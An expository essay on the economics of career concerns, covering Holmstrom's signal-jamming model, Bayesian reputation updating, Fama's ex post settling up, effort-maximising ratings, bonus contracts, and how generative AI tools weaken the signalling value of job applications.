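# Career Concerns, Signal Jamming and Reputation for Competence

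## Reputation for ability: the basic setting

In economics, career concerns are the incentives that arise when a person's current performance changes what others believe about her ability, and so changes her future pay, tenure or the demand for her services. Economists first studied them in company managers and have since applied the same reasoning to politicians, fund managers, forecasters and firms. The models start from a problem of inference, which a simple case illustrates.

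A company appoints a new manager to run one of its divisions. It fixes her first-year salary in advance and promises no bonus. At the end of the year, the board uses the division's profit to decide what to offer her for the second year, and rival companies use the same figure to decide whether to bid for her. The profit depends on her ability, her effort and luck. Neither the board nor the rivals can observe these separately, so they cannot work out exactly how able she is from the profit alone. A good year may come from a gifted manager who made little effort, an ordinary one who worked weekends, or an ordinary one whose main competitor had a fire.

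The Finnish economist Bengt Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, wrote the equation in its simplest form:

output = ability + effort + noise

Ability here is a lasting quality of the manager, and noise stands for luck and measurement error. Output is the sum of ability, effort and noise, so an extra unit of effort raises output by the same amount whatever the manager's ability. Neither the manager nor the people who judge her know her ability. They start with the same belief about it, which is a reasonable assumption if she has never run a division before.

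The manager's second-year salary responds to first-year profit even though no contract links the two. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) attributes this to competition, since an employer who did not reward good performance with higher pay later would lose the employee to another firm. Models of career concerns usually assume the extreme case, in which competing evaluators ("the market") pay the manager exactly what they expect her to produce.

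Effort in this setting is a hidden action, a choice that affects the outcome but that the other party cannot observe. An employer who could see effort could pay for it directly. Employers usually pay for output instead, but output also depends on luck, so, as Holmstrom noted, such a contract exposes the manager to risk. The career-concerns model excludes these contracts to see what reputation can do alone. Reputation cannot motivate the manager if everyone already knows the manager's ability exactly, because a good year then does not change what anyone expects of the next one.

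### How an evaluator revises a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a rational person changes her mind. She weights each possibility by how likely it was beforehand, multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if it were true. Suppose that half of all new managers are able, that able managers have a successful first year with probability 0.8, and that the others do so with probability 0.4. Out of 100 new managers, we would expect 40 able managers and 20 others to succeed. An evaluator who sees a success should put the chance that the manager is able at 40 in 60, or two thirds. Of the 40 managers who fail, 10 are able, so a failure lowers the chance to a quarter.

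Profit comes in amounts, however, and ability comes in degrees. The standard model therefore supposes that ability and noise each follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that they are independent of each other. Noise has a mean of zero. Ability has a mean equal to the evaluator's initial estimate, and its variance measures how unsure the evaluator is. Bayes' rule then takes a very convenient form, which Annie Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, sets out:

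new mean = (1 − w) × prior mean + w × (output − conjectured effort)

w = ability variance / (ability variance + noise variance)

The new mean is the manager's reputation, the evaluator's current best estimate of her ability. It lies between the old estimate and the latest evidence, and the weight w on the evidence depends on how the variance of ability compares with the variance of luck. When managers differ greatly in ability and luck matters little, w is close to one, and a single year's evidence is nearly enough to establish a manager's ability. The estimate barely changes when luck dominates, because w is then close to zero.

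Suppose the prior mean is 0, both variances are 1, and output is 2. The weight is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. If the evaluator thinks effort contributed nothing, the new mean is half of 2, which is 1. If the evaluator expects that effort contributed 0.5, only 1.5 remains as evidence about ability, and the new mean is 0.75. The same output leads to a lower reputation in the second case because the evaluator attributes part of it to effort. If the noise variance were 3, the weight would drop to a quarter and the new mean in the second case to 0.375.

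The evaluator also becomes more certain about ability. In the example, the variance of the belief falls from 1 to one half, whatever the result was. The next result therefore gets less weight. In the second year the weight is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, so a second result that again leaves 1.5 after the subtraction raises the reputation only from 0.75 to 1. By the tenth year the weight is one eleventh. Holmstrom also considered ability that drifts over time, as it might when an industry changes around a manager. The drift keeps adding uncertainty, so the weight on new results settles above zero.

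### Conjectured effort and equilibrium

The 0.5 that the evaluator subtracted is a guess at the manager's effort, which outsiders can't see. To form it, the evaluator has to work out how hard she will choose to work, given how much she dislikes extra work and how much another unit of profit would add to her future salary. But the salary that a given profit brings depends on how much effort evaluators assume, so her effort and their guess depend on each other.

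An equilibrium meets two conditions. The manager chooses the effort that is best for her given how evaluators will read the result, and the effort that evaluators conjecture is the effort she actually chooses. If they subtracted 0.5 from the result to account for effort while the salary at stake led her to choose 0.8, they would overrate every manager in her position by the same amount. The model rules out such a systematic error.

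In the additive model, the circularity between the manager's effort and the market's conjecture about it is easy to resolve. A higher conjecture lowers her reputation at every level of profit, but it does not change how much one more unit of profit adds to her reputation, so her incentive to work harder stays the same. Other technologies can be harder to analyse. If effort multiplies ability, for instance, the amount an hour of work adds to profit depends on the manager's ability.

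Evaluators must still know the manager's tastes and reason correctly from them, which is a strong requirement. Holmstrom assumed that her preferences were public knowledge. That may be roughly right for a board that has watched dozens of people do the same job, but it is less obviously right for a new kind of job or agent, where evaluators have little experience of how much of a result to attribute to effort.

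### Why a reputation has no expected direction

When the conjecture is right, an evaluator who has not yet seen the result expects the manager's reputation, on average, to stay the same. In mathematical terms, the reputation is a martingale. In the example of the 100 managers, a success, which has probability 0.6, raises the belief from 1/2 to 2/3, and a failure, which has probability 0.4, lowers it to 1/4. The average is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 1/2, which is the initial belief. Liang explains that someone who expects further information to change her mind in a particular direction has reason to change it now.

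Reputations can still change. In the normal example, the manager's reputation after one year has a standard deviation of about 0.7 around its starting point, so large moves are common, but they cancel out on average. The property also gives a rough check on evaluators. If reputations in a group of managers rose year after year, one would suspect that the evaluators had started with estimates of ability that were too low or were attributing too little of the managers' performance to effort.

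The martingale breaks, from the manager's point of view, as soon as her effort differs from what evaluators conjecture. In the two-period version of the model that Liang works through, she can expect the following:

expected reputation = prior mean + w × (actual effort − conjectured effort)

Suppose w is one half and evaluators conjecture that the manager's effort is 0.5. If she secretly exerts effort of 1.0, she can expect her reputation to rise by 0.25, and if she secretly exerts none, she can expect it to fall by 0.25. In both cases, evaluators subtract 0.5 from the result instead of her actual effort, and attribute the difference to her ability.

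Economists call this kind of interference signal jamming. Someone takes a hidden action that shifts the evidence others use to judge quality, and she need not know more about that quality than they do. Holmstrom took the name from Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole. In equilibrium the jamming fools no one, because evaluators subtract exactly the effort she supplies from her results. But she can't safely stop, because they would still subtract that effort and underestimate her ability.

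### Two other kinds of reputation

The calculation above depends on the manager sharing the evaluator's uncertainty about her ability. If she privately knew that she was better than the board believed, she would expect her reputation to rise as results came in, and she might look for a way to prove her quality sooner. Signalling theory covers this case. In Spence's *Job Market Signaling*, applicants know how productive they are, and the productive ones acquire education because it costs them less than it costs the others. Employers can see the education, so it can distinguish applicants even if it teaches them nothing. In the career-concerns model, evaluators see only a noisy result of the manager's action, and the action is the only thing she knows that they don't. Able and less able managers choose the same action because none of them knows her own ability.

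A reputation for keeping commitments is different again, because it concerns what someone will choose to do. A supplier has this kind of reputation if she could save money by shipping poor goods but doesn't because buyers would leave. Buyers may already know what she is capable of. One discovered breach can destroy such a reputation, whereas a single bad year lowers an estimate of ability only somewhat.

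### Fama's claim and Holmström's test

The theory grew out of an old worry about large corporations. Their managers do not own them, and their shareholders, who spread their money over many companies, have little reason to watch any one management closely. Managers might therefore shirk or spend the company's money on their own comfort. Eugene Fama (1980) argued in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* that the market for managers prevents much of this. A manager's past successes and failures are information about her talents, so, like a coach's results this season, they affect her next salary even if they don't change her present one.

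Fama described the strongest version of this discipline as full "ex post settling up", in which the manager eventually pays, through lower wages, for everything that her shirking cost the firm. He named three conditions that would together produce it. First, a manager's talents and her taste for comfort on the job must be uncertain and liable to change, so that employers have to infer them from performance. Second, employers must use that information rationally. Fama had no direct evidence that they do, but he cited research on capital markets as a warning against assuming that they don't. Third, the resulting wage changes must matter enough to the manager to remove the temptation to shirk. He conceded that this last condition, stated so generally, amounts to assuming the conclusion, and he used examples to make it more specific.

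In the most precise of these, a manager's underlying productivity changes at random from year to year, and employers pay her what they expect her to produce. A poor result therefore lowers her wages for years afterwards. If employers put half the weight on the latest year, a quarter on the year before, an eighth on the year before that and so on, a $100,000 shortfall costs her $50,000 in the next year's wage, $25,000 in the one after, and eventually $100,000 in total. The weights add up to one however quickly employers learn, so with interest rates at zero, as the example assumes, she gains nothing by shirking.

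Fama considered it an empirical question how far wage revisions discipline managers in any given situation. A manager close to retirement has too little future pay left for them to work, and the prospect of lower pay may not deter outright theft. He thought the pressure could also be too strong, and observed that young economists can easily imagine that the quality of an article matters more to their own market value than to the publisher's revenue.

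Fama traced how a manager's wages respond to a given performance, but he did not derive the effort she would choose when she foresees those wages and employers foresee her choice. Holmstrom set out to do this in a paper he wrote in April 1982 for a volume in honour of Lars Wahlbeck, the rector of a business school in Helsinki. By Holmstrom's account, the volume remained unpublished. The paper first appeared in print in 1999, in the *Review of Economic Studies*, with only minor technical corrections. He found that Fama's conclusion holds under narrow assumptions but not in general.

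## Why agents work harder when their ability is uncertain

To test Fama's claim, Holmstrom removed every incentive except reputation and worked out how much effort a manager would then supply. Her output is still the sum of ability, effort and noise. Her employer pays each year's wage at the start of the year, so nothing she does that year can change it. Competition sets that wage equal to the output employers expect from her, which is her reputation plus the effort they conjecture. She likes money and dislikes effort, and she values a dollar received next year at β dollars today, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1.

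A manager with only one year to work would exert no effort at all under these terms, since she already has her money.

### Two years of work

If she has a second year, her output in the first affects her wage in the second. She will exert no effort in the second year, which is her last. Employers know this, so the second wage equals her reputation alone. One more unit of effort in the first year raises her expected reputation by w, the weight that evaluators put on new evidence. That is worth β × w to her today, and she adds effort until the next unit costs her as much as it brings in:

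marginal cost of effort = β × w

*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) derives this condition and shows that it has a single solution if the marginal cost of effort rises with effort. Liang uses the cost function a²/2, where a is effort, so the marginal cost is a. If ability and noise both have a variance of 1 and the manager does not discount the future, w is one half and she chooses an effort of 0.5.

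Efficient effort is twice as high. Each unit of effort produces a unit of output, so effort is worth supplying until its marginal cost reaches 1, which happens at an effort of 1. Reputation provides only half that incentive because evaluators attribute half of any surprise in her output to luck.

The condition also implies that she works harder when her ability is more uncertain. If the variance of ability were 4, w and her effort would both be 0.8. With a variance of 0.25, both would be 0.2, and if everyone knew her ability exactly, both would be zero. More noise in output reduces her effort, because evaluators learn less from each result and she gains less by improving it.

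The manager herself bears the loss from working too little. Her first-year wage includes the 0.5 that employers expect her effort to produce, and the effort costs her 0.125, which leaves a gain of 0.375. An effort of 1 would add 1 to her wage and cost her 0.5, for a gain of 0.5. She would promise to work harder in return for the higher wage, but nobody could check whether she had kept the promise.

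### Why nobody is fooled and nobody can stop

Evaluators who subtract 0.5 from her output are left with ability plus noise, which is what they would have seen if she had made no effort and they had expected none. In this model, signal jamming therefore changes the output that evaluators see but not how much they learn about her ability.

She would still be worse off if she stopped working. If she makes no effort while evaluators still expect 0.5, they take the missing output as a sign of low ability, and her expected reputation falls by 0.25, as in the earlier example. She saves 0.125 in effort cost but loses 0.25 in wages. Doubling her effort to 1 would also leave her worse off, because it would raise her expected wage by 0.25 but her effort cost by 0.375.

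She cannot escape by announcing that she will take things easy. If evaluators believed her and subtracted nothing for effort, an effort of 0.5 would still be worth making, and it would make her look better than she is. She would therefore work anyway, and evaluators who can reason this out will ignore the announcement. Holmstrom compared her position to a rat race, in which a manager has to supply the effort others expect just to be assessed fairly.

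The argument so far concerns an incentive that is too weak. Over a longer career, the same trap can make people work too hard.

### A long career with fixed ability

When the manager has many years ahead of her, one good result raises every later wage. The size of the effect depends on how quickly later results dilute it. The precision of a belief is one divided by its variance, and each new result adds the precision of the noise to it. If the prior and the noise both have a precision of 1, the belief has a precision of 2 at the start of the second year and rises by 1 each year after that.

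Her reputation is then a plain average. At the start of year 4, for example, it is the average of four numbers, namely the prior estimate and the three results so far, each with conjectured effort subtracted. An extra unit of output in year 1 therefore adds 1/2 to her wage in year 2, 1/3 in year 3 and 1/4 in year 4. For effort in any year t, the general condition is

g′(a) = β × n/h(t+1) + β² × n/h(t+2) + β³ × n/h(t+3) + …

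Here g′(a) is the marginal cost of effort, n is the precision of the noise, and h(t+1) is the precision of the belief about ability at the start of year t+1.

This is the form given in Heinsalu's (2018) *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*. The corresponding sum in Holmstrom's equation (10) starts one year earlier, with the term n/h(t). That term wrongly counts a rise in this year's wage, which the manager has already received and cannot change. The error is large in this example, adding a whole unit to the return in year 1, but Heinsalu found that correcting it does not change the qualitative results.

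With a discount factor of 0.9, the corrected condition gives the following returns. If the cost of effort is again a²/2, the middle column is also the effort she chooses, and the last column gives the value lost compared with an effort of 1.

| Year | Marginal return to effort | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
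| 10 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

In her first year the manager's effort is more than 1.5 times the efficient level. An extra unit of output benefits the employer once, but it raises each of her later wages by a fraction of a unit, and in the first year those raises add up to more than one unit. By year 10 evaluators have seen so many results that one more barely changes their estimate of her ability, and she supplies about half the efficient effort. The overwork in year 1 wastes more than the slack in year 10, so strong career incentives early on aren't obviously good, even for someone who worries mainly about shirking.

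The early overwork depends on patience. In this example, a manager overworks only if her discount factor exceeds about 0.8. With a factor of 0.5, her marginal return in the first year would be only 0.39.

The manager's effort eventually falls towards zero, because evaluators come to know her ability almost exactly. Heinsalu points out that this conclusion needs an assumption Holmstrom did not state, that the manager dislikes even the first bit of effort. If she enjoys the first four hours of the working day, her effort falls to four hours and stays there.

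The calculation is unusually simple because effort enters output additively and all the uncertainty is normally distributed. Dewatripont and colleagues note that in other multi-period models, a manager who works learns privately how productive her effort is and has to plan for what she will learn, a problem they leave aside.

### Ability that drifts

Effort need not fade if ability drifts, because evaluators never become certain of it. In Holmstrom's model, ability changes each year by a random amount with a mean of zero. If the drift and the noise in results both have a variance of 1, the variance of evaluators' belief about ability settles at about 1.62 before each year's result. The result cuts it to about 0.62, and the next year's drift raises it back to 1.62.

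In this stationary state, evaluators give the same weight to the latest result every year. Let μ be the weight they keep on their old estimate, so that 1 − μ goes to the new evidence. When the two variances are equal, μ is about 0.38. An extra unit of effort now raises the manager's reputation by 1 − μ next year. A fraction μ of that rise remains in the year after, μ² in the year after that, and so on. Discounting each of these gains gives

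g′(a) = β(1 − μ) + β²(1 − μ)μ + β³(1 − μ)μ² + …

Each term is βμ times the one before, so the series adds up to

g′(a) = β(1 − μ)/(1 − βμ)

With β at 0.9 and μ at 0.38, the marginal return to effort is about 0.85. The manager's effort is a little below the efficient level, where the return would be 1, but it no longer fades away over her career.

The return rises with patience and with how much ability drifts, and it falls as output gets noisier. Drift and noise matter because they affect how soon the manager collects her reward. If the variance of the noise is 4 times that of the drift, evaluators revise their estimate more slowly and the return falls to 0.78. At 100 times, it falls to 0.46. The wage increases from a year's work still add up to one unit in the long run, but most arrive so late that she discounts them heavily. A more patient manager discounts them less, so a discount factor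 of 0.99 brings the return back to 0.90 even at the 100-to-1 ratio.

Heinsalu found a second slip here. The general equation Holmstrom printed just before his stationary formula multiplies each term by one μ too many, so the stationary formula, though correct, does not follow from it. In the example, the equation as printed would give a return of 0.32 instead of 0.85. It would also imply that a lot of drift weakens the incentive to work, which contradicts Holmstrom's own proposition.

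The path of effort towards the stationary state depends on how much evaluators know at the start. If they know less about a newcomer than they will later know about an established manager, effort starts high and declines. For example, a prior variance of 5 gives a first-year return of 1.11, which then falls towards 0.85. If they know more at the start, effort rises. With a prior variance of 1, the first-year return is only 0.70. Holmstrom thought that the declining path was the common case and that young people therefore overwork, though he conceded that the evidence he cited for it "was not overwhelmingly strong". I can't think of a particular group that the rising path fits, but it could describe someone who enters a volatile industry after long and careful selection.

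### Fama's case and the missing discount factor

If the manager does not discount the future, β is 1 and the stationary formula becomes (1 − μ)/(1 − μ), which equals 1 for any μ. Her effort is then efficient, which is Fama's full settling up.

Holmstrom found it striking that any amount of drift is enough for this result, although effort dies out when there is none. Heinsalu objects that the comparison has no definite answer when β is exactly 1. The manager is supposed to choose the plan with the highest lifetime value, but over an endless career without discounting, part of that value is infinite under every plan, so no plan counts as the best.

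When ability drifts, the condition that equates marginal cost and marginal return still has a finite solution, and a reasonable repair is to define that solution as the manager's choice. This doesn't work when ability is fixed. The return to effort in year 1 is then 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, a sum that grows without limit, so the condition requires infinite effort. Output would be infinite whatever the manager's ability, and evaluators would learn nothing from it. They would consider any finite output impossible, and Bayes' rule cannot be used to determine beliefs after an impossible event.

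The objection weakens Fama's idea less than it may seem to. In the example with equal variances, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a return of 0.98, so very patient managers come close to efficient effort, whatever happens when the discount factor is exactly 1. They must be more patient when evaluators learn more slowly, and a noisy job may require more patience than most people have.

### When output is not a simple sum

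The efficiency result also depends on output being linear in ability. Holmstrom first considered a case in which effort still adds to output but ability enters nonlinearly. For simplicity, he removed the noise. Evaluators who see an extra unit of output infer the ability that would explain it, then pay for what that ability should produce next year. If output is linear in ability, these two steps cancel and the manager gains exactly one unit. Otherwise they generally do not, because her ability will have drifted to a level where a change in ability has a different effect on output. For instance, if output grows exponentially with ability and the drift has a variance of 0.2, an extra unit of output adds about 1.1 to her expected wage, and she works too hard even without the long career of the earlier example.

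In Holmstrom's second example, output is effort multiplied by ability, and the disutility of effort is again half its square. Efficient effort then equals ability, because an hour of work produces more when an abler person does it. Holmstrom calculated that, at this level of effort, the productive return equals ability, while the reputational return equals the square of ability plus the variance of the drift. With a drift variance of 0.1, a manager with an ability of 2 would have a productive return of 2 and a reputational return of 4.1. With an ability of 0.5, the returns would be 0.5 and 0.35. He concluded that people with high reputations work too hard and people with low reputations work too little.

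He did not show the derivation of this formula, and it compares a squared quantity with an unsquared one. The ability level that separates agents who overwork from those who slack therefore depends on the units used to measure output. The example supports his general point, that reputational and productive returns can differ when effort and ability interact, better than it supports the claim about who overworks.

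Job assignment is a more familiar source of curvature. If firms give the largest jobs to the people who seem most able, a small gain in reputation can bring a large gain in pay, and the reward for looking able exceeds the value of the output that made them look able. Holmstrom compared this to students who work hard for grades in a course that teaches them nothing useful.

There can also be more than one equilibrium when effort and ability interact. In the additive model, how much evaluators learn from a result doesn't depend on how much effort they expect. Gan and Li (2025), in *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns*, describe a project where it does depend on expected effort. Without effort, every worker has the same chance of success, and effort helps able workers more than others.

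Suppose that half of all workers are able. Anyone who shirks succeeds with probability 0.3, while an able worker who makes an effort succeeds with probability 0.9 and an ordinary one with probability 0.5. If evaluators expect effort, a success raises their estimate of the probability that a worker is able from 0.50 to 0.64, and a failure lowers it to 0.17. Effort raises the worker's chance of success by 0.4 on average, so it improves his expected reputation by about 0.19. If evaluators expect shirking, they attribute success to luck, and effort does nothing for his reputation. A worker who finds effort as unpleasant as losing 0.1 of reputation will therefore work in the first case and shirk in the second, so the evaluators' expectations are correct in both cases.

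Gan and Li show that an equilibrium with effort and one with shirking can both exist when effort makes performance more informative about skill, and they study bonuses that rule out the shirking equilibrium. In such jobs, uncertainty about ability makes people work only if evaluators expect them to, because evaluators who expect shirking will not treat the results as evidence of skill.

### Aversion to risk

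The manager in all these examples cares only about her average wage. Real managers usually dislike uncertainty about their income, and a reputation exposes them to a lot of it.

Disliking risk need not make her work less. Suppose that, in the two-year example, effort costs her money, which she pays out of the second wage. An extra unit of effort raises every possible wage by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged, so she still chooses 0.5. She is worse off, though, because she carries a risk she would pay to avoid.

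Effort may even rise if it makes her less comfortable instead of costing her money. Dewatripont and colleagues give the condition for a risk-averse worker on an explicit bonus, and we can substitute the reputational wage for the bonus. The return to effort is then β × w times the average value to her of an extra dollar across all the wages she might receive. An extra dollar is worth most to her after a bad year, so she works harder partly to protect herself against a poor reputation. With a standard utility function, in which the value of an extra dollar is e^(−wage), her effort in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.64.

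An employer could remove the risk by guaranteeing her the same wage in both years, but rivals would bid away managers whose reputations rose, leaving the employer to pay the full guarantee to those whose reputations fell. Holmstrom regarded this lack of protection against risk as the most obvious reason firms would still need explicit contracts.

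## How ratings, disclosure and pay contracts change the incentive

In the two-year example, the manager supplies an effort of 0.5 because evaluators raise their estimate of her ability by 0.5 for each extra unit of output. The size of that increase depends on the information they see, so whoever controls that information has some control over how hard she works. For example, if her employer also circulated her test scores, or reported her results only as a grade, evaluators would draw different conclusions from the same year's work, and she would choose a different effort.

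### When more information raises effort

Dewatripont and colleagues derived a condition that applies to any kind of evidence. Without discounting, it is

marginal cost of effort = covariance of ability and the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the proportional change in the probability of a piece of evidence when effort rises slightly. It is positive for evidence that indicates more effort and negative for evidence that indicates less. The covariance is large when effort and ability produce similar evidence. In the additive model, the covariance equals w, the weight on new evidence.

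Suppose evaluators also see the manager's score on an aptitude test she took before she started. The score is her ability plus an error with a variance of 1. It cuts the variance of their belief about her ability from 1 to 0.5 before any output arrives. The weight they put on output becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, so her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

Information about luck has the opposite effect. If an industry report lets evaluators account for half the variance of the noise, the weight they put on output rises to 1/(1 + 0.5), and her effort rises to 0.67.

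Dewatripont and colleagues give a general rule for such cases, subject to some regularity conditions. With output held fixed, an extra signal weakens the incentive if it suggests higher ability but lower effort, or the reverse. A high test score has this effect, because it suggests higher ability, and a more able manager needs less effort to reach the same output. The signal strengthens the incentive if it shifts estimates of ability and effort in the same direction. Evidence of good luck lowers both, since a lucky manager needs less ability and less effort to reach a given output.

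An evaluator who sees less detail can also motivate more effort. Suppose a student's grade is ability plus effort, ability is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, and the student can choose an effort of 1 at a cost of 0.5. If employers see exact grades and expect no effort, working helps only a student of ability 0, who is then mistaken for one of ability 1. The expected gain is one third, which is less than the cost, so students make no effort.

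If employers see only whether the grade is at least 1 and expect no effort, they infer an average ability of 3 from a pass and 0 from a fail. Working guarantees a pass, so the expected gain from working rises to 1 and students work. Once employers expect students to work, they infer an average ability of only 2 from a pass, but shirking would still cost a student 2/3 on average. The example relies on the gap between abilities of 1 and 5. Dewatripont and colleagues show that exact grades motivate more effort than pass/fail grades when ability and noise have log-concave distributions, a class that includes the normal.

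### Ratings that maximise effort

A rater who sees all the evidence can choose how much of it to pass on. Hörner and Lambert (2021), in *Motivational Ratings*, found that the rating that maximises effort is a weighted sum of past observations. Its weights generally differ from those of the most accurate rating.

The working-paper version, Hörner and Lambert (2020), illustrates why with a rater who sees two signals, one equal to effort plus noise and the other to ability plus noise. If she publishes both, evaluators judge ability from the second alone, so the worker has no reason to make an effort. If she publishes only a weighted sum, evaluators can't separate effort from ability, so effort improves the worker's reputation.

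A larger weight on the effort signal gives the worker more influence over the rating but makes evaluators respond less to the rating. When each noise term has a variance of 1 and ability has a variance of V, the weight on the effort signal that maximizes effort is 1/(1 + 1/√(V + 1)). With V = 3, this weight is two thirds and effort is 0.75, compared with 0.6 under equal weights. However, the rating tells evaluators less about ability than the two signals would, leaving a variance of 1.875 instead of 0.75.

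A rater who sees only output can raise effort by changing how much weight the rating gives to each year's results. Suppose a worker works for three years and has a discount factor of 0.5, and the variance of ability is 8 and that of noise is 1. Evaluators see his first-year output before setting his second wage, but they base his third wage only on a new rating. The most accurate rating would weight the first two years equally, and his efforts in those years would total 0.80. The effort-maximising rating puts a weight of 1.55 on the second year and −0.55 on the first, which raises the total to 0.92.

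A good first year therefore lowers the worker's third-year rating. The negative weight on the first year allows the rating to respond more strongly to second-year effort than to ability. His first-year effort falls from 0.56 to 0.34, but second-year effort rises from 0.24 to 0.58.

The same pattern can occur over an endless career. Hörner and Lambert consider ability that keeps changing but drifts back towards its average, and they measure time so that it does so at a rate of 1. If the worker's discount rate is r and an accurate evaluator would discount old results at rate κ, the best weight on a result of age t is proportional to

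e^(−κt) + [√r(1 − √r)/(κ − √r)] × e^(−rt)

With r = 3 and κ = 4, a good result raises the rating for about 0.6 units of time and lowers it afterwards. With r = 0.5, the second term is positive, and good results count for longer than they would in the most accurate rating. With r = 1, the most accurate rating is also the most motivating.

The rater must commit to these weights because she might later prefer to tell evaluators what she really believes. Hörner and Lambert consider the model most relevant to public agencies that rate teachers or surgeons. They also note that many firms judge managers against the previous year's performance, though firms may have other reasons to do this.

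### Colleagues' results and public ratings

Most employers rate several people at once. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) considers colleagues whose abilities are correlated, perhaps because a firm recruited them from the same pool. When one does well, evaluators think better of the others' ability. They also attribute more of the others' output to ability and less to effort, so publishing a colleague's result weakens the incentive in the same way the aptitude test does.

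The table applies Yildirim's formulas to two workers with the same effort cost as before. Their abilities have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and their noise terms are independent. Only a worker's own potential employers see a confidential rating.

| Noise variance | Effort if evaluators see both results | Effort if they see only the worker's own result | Effort under the best confidential rating | Weight on colleague's result, relative to own |
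|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.86 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.22 |

When output is precise, the best confidential rating gives a worker a lower score if a colleague does well. This removes some of the ability they share from the rating, so individual effort counts for more. When output is noisy, evaluators would barely react to a worker's own result, so the best rating adds the colleague's result to make it informative enough to affect his pay.

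If ratings are public, evaluators can combine them, and the employer can't hide a colleague's result from one worker's evaluators while showing it to another's. Yildirim proves that public ratings never produce more effort than the best confidential ones. If workers find effort equally hard, the best public rating discloses everything, which gives the efforts in the table's second column. If some find it much easier than others, withholding some information can be better. In an example with three workers, one of whom finds effort much easier, the employer publishes a number based almost entirely on that worker's output and the difference between the other two workers' outputs.

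Yildirim concludes that employers prefer confidential ratings and workers prefer public ones, because expected future pay is the same under both and workers put in less effort when ratings are public. The workers' preference depends on the starting wage being the same under both systems. If employers competed for workers in advance and paid them for their expected effort, as in Holmstrom's model, workers would share the gain from a rating that brought effort closer to the efficient level. Yildirim cites a survey in which about 60 percent of American private-sector workers reported that their employer banned or discouraged discussion of pay. That is consistent with employers preferring confidential ratings, but they may also want pay secrecy because it helps them in wage bargaining.

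### Bonuses that fill the gap

An employer who can tie pay to output by contract need not rely on reputation alone. Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy added bonuses to the additive model in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* (1992). Each year the manager receives a base salary plus a share b of her output, and competition makes her total expected pay equal to her expected output.

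In her second and last year only the bonus motivates her. A larger share increases her effort but exposes her to more risk. If her effort cost is a²/2 and R measures her aversion to risk, the best share is

b₂ = 1/(1 + R × variance of second-year output, given the first year's result)

In the first year an extra unit of output earns her b₁ immediately. It also raises her second-year base salary by (1 − b₂)w, because the remaining share b₂ of her expected ability reaches her through the later bonus. With no discounting, V for the variance of ability and N for that of the noise, the best first-year share is

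b₁ = 1/(1 + R(V + N)) − (1 − b₂)w − R × b₂ × V/(1 + R(V + N))

The first term is the share that would balance effort against risk if there were no second year. The second subtracts the incentive that her career already provides. The third is a form of insurance, since low ability would reduce her output in both years and the second-year bonus already exposes her to that risk.

With V and N equal to 1 and R equal to 0.5, the bonus share is 0.14 in the first year and 0.57 in the second. Over a longer career, the incentive from reputation shrinks as retirement approaches, so the bonus has to grow. Gibbons and Murphy also tested this prediction on executives' pay. If V were 2, the first-year share would be −0.12, so the contract would penalise output to offset an excessive career incentive. The result depends on risk aversion. A risk-neutral manager would receive her whole output as a bonus in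 both years, and her reputation would not affect her pay.

Evaluators' expectations can also affect the bonus an employer has to pay. In Gan and Li's project example, effort raises the chance of success by 0.4 on average. A worker's reputation is 0.48 higher after a success than after a failure if evaluators expect effort, but the same after either if they expect shirking. Suppose the disutility of effort is 0.3, in the same units as reputation. The worker then needs a success bonus of 0.27 if evaluators expect effort and 0.75 if they expect shirking. An employer who pays 0.27 may therefore get either effort or shirking.

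Paying everyone a bonus slightly above 0.75 would guarantee effort, but Gan and Li found that the employer can guarantee it more cheaply by giving identical workers different bonuses. Evaluators know the distribution of bonuses but not which worker gets which bonus. If half the workers get just over 0.75, they will work regardless of what evaluators believe. Evaluators must then expect at least half the group to work, which makes success worth at least 0.2 in reputation, so the rest will work for just over 0.55. With many bonus levels instead of two, the average bonus falls to about 0.54. The saving disappears if evaluators can see each worker's contract.

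### Work produced with AI help

Workers can use generative AI to improve their output in ways that evaluators may not be able to see. In the additive model, a predictable improvement does not weaken the incentive, because evaluators subtract it along with the effort they expect. But if the improvement varies unpredictably between workers with a variance of 2, the total noise variance in the two-year example rises from 1 to 3, and effort falls from 0.5 to 0.25. An AI tool can also take over the part of a job in which able people used to stand out. If a unit of ability adds only half a unit to measured output but keeps its full value in future work, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

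In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied written applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. They used a language model to score how closely each application was tailored to the job, and click data to measure how long the applicant spent on it. Before language models were widely used, making an application one standard deviation more tailored improved the applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After the models came into wide use, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted completion. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, more tailored ones tended to reflect less effort.

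To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a signalling model to the earlier data and simulated a market in which applications reveal nothing. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fell by 5 percent and total surplus by 1 percent. In practice, employers may find substitutes for the lost signal. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, cite research by Cui and colleagues in which an AI writing tool halved the link between cover-letter quality and callbacks, and employers gave more weight to work histories. Such substitutes may not replace much of the lost information, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that observable characteristics, including reputation on the platform, explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability.

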